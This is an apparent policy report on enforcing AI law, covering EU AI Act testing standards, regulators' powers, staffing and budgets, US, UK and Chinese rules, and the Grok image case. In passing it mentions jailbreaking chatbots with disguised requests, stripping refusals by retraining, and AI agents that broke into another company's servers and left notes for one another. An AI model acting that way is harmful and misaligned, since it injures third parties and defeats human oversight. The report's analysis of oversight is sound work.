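An authority could test the public product with plain requests and then with disguised ones. Under the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), developers should allow for foreseeable ways round their safeguards. That probably includes disguises that circulate online, but probably not retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals, because that looks like a "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define.

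If 12 of 1,000 independent attempts produce a prohibited image, the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 2.1 per cent. At 1.2 per cent, a user would have an even chance of getting a prohibited image within about 58 tries. That seems reproducible enough, but the regulation does not specify the rate at which an output counts as reproducible.

The law gives no rate for "reliably prevent" either. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. This standard is weaker than the article's, since a developer could sufficiently reduce the likelihood without bringing it near zero. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but cannot override its articles, so a court might hold developers to the stricter wording.

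The reference to the state of the art does let the authority compare tools, for example by running the same 1,000 attempts on a rival's. If the rival's tool produced no prohibited images, the difference would be very unlikely to be luck, because the chance that all 12 failures would fall on the first of two equally safe tools is about 1 in 4,000. The authority could therefore show that a developer had fallen behind its competitors without setting a threshold for the whole industry. If every tool on the market were equally weak, however, the comparison would not reveal the weakness, and the authority would have to decide for itself how much reduction is sufficient.

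Reliable prevention, as defined at the start, requires both a stated rate and stated conditions. EU law now sets many of the conditions and leaves the rate to authorities and courts. That is defensible because a suitable rate depends on the product. But authorities then need staff who can design tests and defend them against a developer's experts.

Developers also need evidence. William Fry advises them to keep a written assessment of whether prohibited output is foreseeable, the results of tests on their safeguards, and a procedure for acting on reports of misuse. It doubts that terms of use alone would satisfy the test. A developer that had good filters but ignored reports of misuse would probably also fail, because the test covers correction as well as prevention. The recitals make some allowance for how a developer releases its system, such as by publishing it for anyone to download.

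Testing whether a system can produce child abuse material is also difficult, because producing it is normally a crime even for a tester. According to the recitals, the ban does not prevent legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence for it. A test could therefore be lawful in one member state and legally risky in another, which matters if 27 countries share enforcement.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times (2026). The draft supplements the existing guidelines on prohibited practices, according to the Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. The existing guidelines date from February 2025 and do not cover the new ban, so authorities and developers have had to rely mainly on the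 recitals at first.

### Duties for the most capable models

The ban would not cover the attack plans that GAO obtained from four chatbots. For such harms, the AI Act relies on broader duties for developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

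These are duties to manage risk, and none of them requires a developer to reliably prevent a particular output. An authority that gets a bomb plan out of a chatbot has to show that the developer's risk assessment or mitigation was inadequate. That is a much larger inquiry than for a prohibited image, where the authority can apply the test in Article 5(1a) directly. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is also lower, at 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

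So the EU applies its strictest prevention standard to intimate images and abuse material, and a looser one to harms that could kill many people. This is partly because an investigator can usually recognise a prohibited image on sight, whereas dangerous instructions can be hard to tell from legitimate chemistry. That difference justifies different standards, but not necessarily a lower fine for the more serious harm.

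Most leading developers rely on the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the systemic-risk duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Under the code, a developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, so the AI Office largely judges the developer's reasoning.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the code's commitment to assign four responsibilities within a company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published this interpretation, with a detailed checklist, in October 2026, 15 months after the code.

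An inspector can check these arrangements without understanding how a model works, and they are relevant to real failures. Before the Hugging Face attack, for instance, clearly assigned responsibility might have led someone at OpenAI to question the on-call staff's advice to let a suspicious run continue. But a well-organised company can still have a model that gives dangerous answers.

The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so its duties may not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. Signatories to the code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, but this covers only models they eventually put on the market.

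### What EU authorities may do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's three main powers over general-purpose models as steps of increasing severity. The office can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the EU's scientific panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code, through a software interface or other technical means. Finally, the office can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

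Developers that refuse information or access risk a fine. The office can also settle a case by making a developer's promises legally binding, as the Commission does in competition cases. It says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers if these fail. This is a reasonable way to learn about a new industry, but outsiders cannot tell whether the talks are making progress.

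Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for now the office's powers mainly apply to newer models, which are also more capable.

The Omnibus has given the AI Office a second set of powers, over finished AI products. It alone supervises most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This probably includes most well-known chatbots. A national authority would normally supervise a small company's undressing app built on somebody else's model. If a national authority refers a case to the office, the office has up to four months to tell it whether it will take the case. At the faster of the two rates discussed earlier, the length of the tasks that models can complete would double in that time.

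For these products, the office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs an inspection, the member state must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is needed. The office can also order a company to keep data, give access to its system and explain how it works.

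Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and most leading developers do their research in the United States, so an inspector could search a sales office in Dublin but not a laboratory in San Francisco. The office can partly make up for this by ordering a company to provide data and remote access, and by imposing daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, that is up to about €2.7 million a day.

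These powers apply almost entirely after release. A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to put a new general-purpose model on the market. The main exception is for certain high-risk products that will need outside assessment before sale. Where the office supervises such a product, it will be responsible for the assessment and will delegate the work to accredited testing bodies.

### The duties the EU postponed

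The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Most were due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned for those products.

Its recitals give two main reasons: the technical standards and guidance that companies need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that should supervise them. The delay in standards is partly outside governments' control because European standards bodies write them. The reference to late authorities is an official admission in law that part of the EU's supervisory system was not ready on time.

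The recitals also list the dangers that the postponed rules address, including "unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy" and vulnerability to attack. These are largely the defects that developers say they cannot yet eliminate. Hospitals and employers will therefore use AI systems for at least another year before the AI Act's main safeguards against those defects apply. Data protection, product safety and discrimination law already apply.

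The Commission proposed tying the delay to the readiness of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to change the law a second time.

The delay also exempts more systems from the rules. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption extends to further units of the same type and model, so companies have some reason to launch early. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. For software that developers update often, the exemption may not last long, but an authority will have to decide which updates are significant.

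### The United States

No federal law requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing. The executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing for "covered frontier models", and Mondaq considers federal regulation particularly unlikely now that this program exists. Even if CAISSI finds a serious danger in a model, it cannot order the developer to delay release.

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. AP reported it as an agreement to "self-police". No court can enforce the accord. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might still pursue a company that publicly broke its promises, but it would have to prove that the company misled consumers.

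US federal law on intimate images takes a different approach from the EU's. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not require companies whose tools generate such images to prevent them.

California has gone furthest in regulating frontier developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that their model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its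 own plan, but the developer chooses what the plan promises, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The act covers developers' internal use of their models, which the EU's rules may not. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. However, loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If agents broke into another company's servers but injured nobody, the break-in might not count unless the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

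*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of California's incident rules with the EU's. The comparison found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. A near miss is often the least harmful warning available. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May 2026 harmed nobody, but they foreshadowed the attack in July.

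New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that prohibition, which was the closest either state came to giving authorities the power to stop a release.

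Laws with catastrophe thresholds do not protect a single user in distress, so states have dealt with chatbots and mental health separately. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. This requirement is close to the EU's standard, but it does not specify how reliably the protocol must work. Illinois avoided the question of reliability in August 2025 by prohibiting companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Inspectors can enforce this ban by checking what a company sells, but it does not cover a general chatbot that a troubled teenager confides in.

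### Britain and China

Britain has no general law on frontier models, so Anthropic was free to release Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for doing so, since the institute had already worked with Mythos 5 and a minor update may have differed little from it. But the institute had no power to insist on checking this.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal framework "patchy and confused". The committee was looking at AI and human rights across the whole economy, so its finding is evidence against the British approach of leaving AI to existing sector regulators, but weaker evidence about how well anyone could supervise the largest developers. The committee wants new legislation, but the government had not published a consultation on a bill when Mondaq reviewed the government's position that month.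 Sector regulators can impose heavy penalties within their own fields. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

China requires much more before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets numerical targets. A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse.

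These targets are the clearest official statement of how often a model may fail, but they are lenient for dangerous misuse, since a model could pass while giving an unacceptable answer to one question in ten. The questions also come from a prepared list, whereas GAO's investigators changed their approach until they succeeded. Much of the prohibited content is political, so passing is evidence of censorship as well as safety.

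The table covers the authorities with the most direct role. "Stop a release" includes removing a product already on sale.

| Authority | See a model before release | Stop a release | Punish afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers must notify it of models with systemic risk, but it runs no routine tests | No approval needed, but it can restrict, withdraw or recall | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for model duties, and 7% or €35 million for banned systems |
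| EU national authorities | No general right for chatbots | Can order withdrawal of products they supervise | Up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned systems |
| US CAISSI | Only by agreement | No | No |
| US Commerce Department | Through CAISSI | Has used export controls to suspend access | For breaches of export controls |
| California | Summaries of risks from internal use | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
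| New York, from January 2027 | No routine tests | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK AISI | Only by agreement | No | No |
| Ofcom | No | No power to refuse approval | Up to 10% of revenue or £18 million for services it regulates |
| China's internet regulator | Yes, for public services | Yes, by withholding registration | Yes, including suspension |

### Other countries

Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory, yet their citizens use frontier developers' models. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, as of 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

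Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, and 11 had provisions in all four. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on its findings, and CAISSI and UK AISI also lack it.

Existing prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how people use an AI system as what the system can do. Authorities enforcing rules on use usually have to wait until somebody has misused the system. The EU's test for image tools is unusual because it lets an authority act against a product with inadequate safeguards before identifying a particular victim.

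The mapping is a working paper, and its count of provisions is a crude measure because one enforceable duty can matter more than 20 paragraphs in a national strategy. A low share of binding provisions may result as much from governments publishing many strategy papers as from governments avoiding legislation. The finding that no other jurisdiction in the sample requires developers to evaluate their models is more informative, because it does not depend on how many provisions each country has.

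Schwab and colleagues also consider the objection that such countries should not try to regulate frontier developers. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that these countries have little leverage over American companies and would do better to govern how people use AI within their borders. Governing use is a sensible priority for hospitals, schools and banks, where the user is easy to find, but it would not help much against an agent that attacks foreign servers from a developer's own test environment.

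People outside the EU may still benefit from EU law, but researchers disagree about how much. Some argue that developers can write extra documentation for Europe while selling the same model everywhere. Others argue that the code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would cost too much. Either outcome is possible, depending on the safeguard. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests to undress people in photographs will probably do so for all users, but it can turn a server-side filter on or off by country.

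## Staff, money and independence of the authorities

The AI Office can now demand a model's source code, but this helps only if somebody there can analyse it. In July 2026 the office had 145 staff, about half of them in the two units that enforce the AI Act. UK AISI is larger. CAISI has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget and no permanent director.

| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Money | Leadership |
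|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 (July 2026) | Most of a safety unit of about 40 (2026) | €46.5 million at the start | Part of the European Commission; new lead scientific adviser (August 2026) |
| UK AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | About 90 (August 2025) | £100 million at the start; roughly $80 million a year (November 2026) | Chaired by Ian Hogarth (September 2025) |
| US CAISSI | – | – | $10 million a year (November 2026) | No permanent director; the head of NIST is acting director (November 2026) |

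These figures have different dates and do not all measure the same thing. The British staff numbers and the two starting sums come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The staff numbers are more than a year old, and the starting sums may each cover more than one year. The annual budgets come from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which puts CAISSI's $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, implying roughly $80 million for the British body.

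AP calls CAISSI "tiny" but gives no headcount. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 33 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

### Counting the AI Office's staff

In 2026, officials, campaigners and journalists put the AI Office's staff at more than 140, about 70, 40, 38, 36 and 35. Most of these figures are compatible because they count different groups of people.

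Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the European Commission's AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On 30 July, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported a Commission official's more detailed count of 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The other 73 work in the remaining four teams, including "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI for Societal Good".

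The figure of 36 comes from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and refers to the unit that evaluates models. This is almost certainly the safety unit, counted slightly differently or on a different day. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined, one fewer than the sum of the official's figures.

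Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Her number fits the compliance unit alone. But a case against a frontier model developer needs evaluators as well as lawyers, so 72 is a better estimate of the staff available for the Act's rules on these models. It is still an upper limit, because the compliance unit also handles other parts of the Act.

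The 38 extra posts are separate from the 38 people already in the safety unit. Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed the posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was "now expanding" the office by 38 people. Politis reports that the Commission had advertised contract positions in the two units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. None of these posts could therefore be counted as working capacity when enforcement began in August 2026. If the Commission fills all 38, the two units will have about 110 people.

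The office's workload is also growing, because the Digital Omnibus made it responsible for many finished AI products. In a financial statement attached to the original proposal, the Commission listed the resulting work: examining documents, training data and source code, supervising tests in real conditions, handling serious incidents and complaints, and imposing penalties. The office must also set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision, by 2028. The Commission justified the 38 posts by these new enforcement tasks, so the posts may not give the office any more time for each frontier model.

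The same statement proposes measuring the office's progress by the number of AI systems it supervises and the number of companies asking to join the sandbox. Neither indicator measures whether the office finds dangerous models.

### How many people would be enough

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain concluded that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate for its duties. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Christoph does not give the calculation behind this figure, which makes it difficult to judge, because any such estimate depends mainly on how many developers the office has to supervise and how closely.

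Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, count 24 signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose models. The present 72 staff amount to three per signatory, and 160 would amount to nearly seven. If the office concentrated on five leading developers, as Touzet broadly recommends, it would already have about 14 people for each, and 160 staff would give it 32. Reaching 160 by 2030 would require growth of about 22 per cent a year. This pace is achievable, since the office as a whole grew from 125 people in late 2025 to 145 in July 2026.

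The experts who led the drafting of the code similarly proposed 100 full-time staff in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts later asked for 160 by 2030 in an open letter. The letter uses Pour Demain's number and date, so it shows support for the estimate but probably isn't independent confirmation. Transformer also mentioned 160 in September 2025, but as the staff of the entire AI Office.

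Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* is more favourable, calling the office "comparatively well-staffed" though short of money. This is reasonable if the comparison is with other public bodies on the continent, which have only begun to build expertise in frontier models. It is harder to defend if the comparison is with the Commission's own team for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that that team was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

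Criticism grew in the autumn, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Voss blamed the Commission's working methods, which extra staff alone would not change. Satariano and Kang's New York Times inquiry also found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement, and that the office was still acquiring the technical knowledge it needed.

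The office can call on outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the scientific panel of 60 experts had held its first meeting and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become lead scientific adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model, also supports the Commission. But the panel only advises, and its members cannot replace 60 full-time evaluators. Christoph adds that very few independent experts are qualified to assess a frontier model, so the office will often compete with developers and other governments for them.

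### National authorities and sector regulators

The Commission warns that enforcement depends on member states designating their authorities and giving them adequate resources. In its financial statement for the Omnibus, it acknowledges that member states struggle to find specialists and gives this as a reason for moving some supervision to Brussels.

Germany's draft law of September 2025 provided for 100 full-time staff at its national authority. That is more than the AI Office's two enforcement units have now, although the German staff would also run a regulatory sandbox and an advice service for companies. The French economy ministry's draft, published the same month, divided supervision among many existing regulators and created no new ones, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*. A French company would mostly deal with a regulator that already knows its industry, but each regulator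 would need some staff who understand AI, and there may not be enough of these specialists.

French ministries have so far shared AI resources poorly. IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026), an official review by three French inspectorates, found that departments were separately developing tools for the same general tasks, such as summarising and translation, and that national management did not encourage them to pool their work. The review covers how public bodies use AI, not whether a regulator could examine a developer's product. A medicines inspector may use a chatbot to summarise files and still be unable to tell whether a company's safety test had a large enough sample.

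British sector regulators told Parliament in February 2026 that a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle to regulating AI, Computer Weekly reported. They have an obvious interest in saying this to the people who influence their budgets. An audit of the claim would have to test whether staff could find the faults in a real AI evaluation, because counting people with "AI" in their job titles would reveal little.

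### Pay and computing power

Gardhouse and colleagues compare base pay, in US dollars, at the public bodies with pay at METR and in the European offices of leading AI companies.

| Employer | Senior technical roles | Policy roles | Legal roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 | 52,000–109,000 | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI | 126,000–175,000 | 49,000–74,000 | 58,000–101,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 | – | – |
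| Leading AI companies | 241,000–422,000, with some above 724,000 | About 199,000–290,000 | About 199,000–290,000 |

The AI Office's highest salary for engineers is lower than UK AISI's lowest, and less than half the companies' lowest. But the AI Office pays lawyers and policy officials about as well as UK AISI does, or better. Low pay therefore mainly makes it harder to hire the people who would test models.

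The gap in take-home pay between the two public bodies is probably smaller than the table shows, because EU officials pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax and many receive an allowance for living abroad. The gap between the public bodies and the companies may be larger than shown, because the company figures leave out shares. The company figures are also less reliable, because they come from websites where employees report their own salaries.

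UK AISI hired faster partly because of pay and partly because the British government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Hogarth told Transformer that this freedom let it work like a start-up within government. The AI Office has to follow the Commission's slow recruitment rules and faces pressure to balance nationalities. At least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

Evaluators also need computing power, especially to test agents. If each of the 17,500 clean tests in the earlier example of a persistent user were an agent task lasting an hour, one copy of the model would need to run continuously for two years. An authority can run many copies at once, but it has to pay for them. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a UK AISI finding from March 2026 that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers give them a larger computing budget. An authority that limits computing to save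 money could therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers. The AI Office's plans for obtaining computing power are unclear, and the AI Act does not specify where it should come from. Renting it from a commercial cloud provider may be unsuitable for tests that involve sensitive data or privileged access to a model. The shortage is partly regional. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75 per cent.

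People also have to examine the results. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so someone has to review every step.

### What a budget or a headcount can show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has about $2.1 billion a year for regulating drugs, some 210 times CAISSI's budget. But it also oversees far more products, including more than 20,000 approved prescription drugs by its own count, which leaves about $105,000 per drug. If CAISSI tested 20 models a year, it would have $500,000 per model, nearly five times as much.

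Neither ratio is a good guide to what CAISSI needs. A drug has a few approved uses, whereas hundreds of millions of people may ask one chatbot about anything. Drug companies also pay for the clinical trials, and the FDA's staff examine the results and decide whether to approve the drug. CAISSI has to run its own tests and does not approve products. The comparison does show that Congress will pay for a large expert regulator once the law requires companies to prove their products safe before sale.

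Headcounts can also mislead. Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR employs 30 people to study almost only the risks from agents, and they doubt that the AI Office can cover every risk with its present staff. But METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a small expert team can do, while UK AISI, a much larger body, took three days to notice what its own agents were doing to outsiders.

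A small team is good at finding a fault, but enforcement takes more people. The AI Office has to define the breach, answer the developer's lawyers and defend its decision in court. It has also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. If each formal case occupied ten people for a year, the 72 staff in the two units could handle seven cases a year and do nothing else. Expertise would shorten cases, but 30 specialists still could not pursue every large developer at once.

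### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI's leadership has been unstable throughout 2026. A new director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has filled in since, and other staff have left too.

The centre has also suddenly stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In August, Congress began asking why. Publication matters more for CAISI than for a regulator with legal powers, because CAISI cannot order a developer to fix a fault, and the prospect of a critical public report is one of its few ways to put pressure on a company. It may still be passing its findings to developers or other parts of the government, but outsiders cannot tell.

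*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, AP reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions.

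Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Trump has also put his director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, thinks this makes model safety a matter of national security, decided in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

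Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. An unnamed White House official, speaking to The Information, cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department as a reason for the move. With $10 million and no permanent leader, the centre probably had little influence where it was. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, though a company may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator that can compel it.

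The two readings are compatible, since CAISSI could gain money and influence while losing the freedom to publish. Congress was already asking in August why publication had stopped, so the plan to move the officials cannot explain it. The invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross came earlier, in about April, but nobody has shown that they had anything to do with the halt. CAISSI's independence was also limited before the move, because a director who can be gone within days is poorly placed to publish something the administration dislikes. The critics' fears will look exaggerated if the centre starts publishing results again, including ones that embarrass American developers, but a larger budget alone would not answer them.

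The AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose leaders also have to consider relations with Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Officials preparing a case against an American developer will know that their superiors may have to weigh it against a trade dispute. UK AISI depends on developers for access to their models, and developers can release a model without granting that access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

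## How authorities handled five cases

An authority's handling of real cases is better evidence of what it will do than its powers and budget are. Five cases from 2026 involve authorities in Britain, the EU, the United States and Australia. They differ in who noticed the problem, how long an authority took to learn of it, what power it used and what changed.

### Grok's images of real people

Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, can give the chatbot Grok instructions in public posts. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on X. Users then told Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts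 the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

Outsiders noticed quickly because the images were public. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of its sample, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect British users. X restricted the feature on 8 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

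X made its first change before either investigation began. Ofcom's deadline or the public outcry may have sped up that change, but the dates alone are not enough to distinguish their effects.

Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that under Britain's Online Safety Act, an AI-generated image shared on a social network counts as user content, like a photograph. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal images before changing its service, took proportionate steps to keep them from users and removed them swiftly. But the Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, does not search several websites and cannot produce pornography. In an October statement, Ofcom said that gaps in the Act's treatment of chatbots had prevented it from investigating images created in the separate Grok app. Ofcom's power to investigate an image may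 therefore depend on whether the user opened Grok within X or in the separate app.

In January Ofcom promised to give the investigation the highest priority. Nine months later it had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. If it concludes that X probably did, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before it can make a final decision and impose a fine. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

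On 30 October, a court dismissed challenges by X, Meta and TikTok to Ofcom's information notices, making the regulator's power to demand information more secure. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that Ofcom decides what information it requires, and the court asks only whether that judgement was rational. A company can still argue that a notice is disproportionate, but it needs evidence of the extra burden. Ofcom can send notices to anyone it believes has relevant information, so it may be able to question a developer whose chatbot the Act does not otherwise cover.

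The investigation has already led to changes in both services. Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could still open some pornography on X, and X fixed this. SpaceXAI blocked the separate Grok app from generating images of real people in revealing clothes, even though Ofcom had told the public that it could not investigate those images. SpaceXAI later stopped users with British internet addresses from generating pornographic images in the app.

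But these restrictions need testing. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images of people after users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom is checking X's figures on hate and terror content against its own tests. It has promised to monitor the Grok restrictions but has not said how.

The EU is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X did this for Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok functions that critically affected the platform's risks.

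An authority can check much of this without testing a model, by seeing whether a risk report covers Grok. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X could answer that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle argues that the assessment should have included it whether it is part of X's service or a related system.

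The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December, 311 days after opening it. In December 2025, two years after opening an earlier investigation, it fined X €120 million for other breaches, including misleading verification badges, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in January 2028. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only one other fine under the Act, €200 million for the online marketplace Temu.

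Vergnolle doubts that adding new rules, such as the EU's ban on undressing tools, is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. This is reasonable, given that an investigation of such visible harm is still open after ten months. But the Digital Services Act applies to Grok mainly through X, whereas the ban applies to the image tool itself, even if it isn't part of a social network. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that when the ban took effect in December, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Apple, Google and Meta about how they protect users from such tools. The Act is therefore still useful for regulating the app stores and search engines that lead people to the tools.

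### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The US Commerce Department acted much faster in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreign recipients. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the department cited national security risks, and the White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

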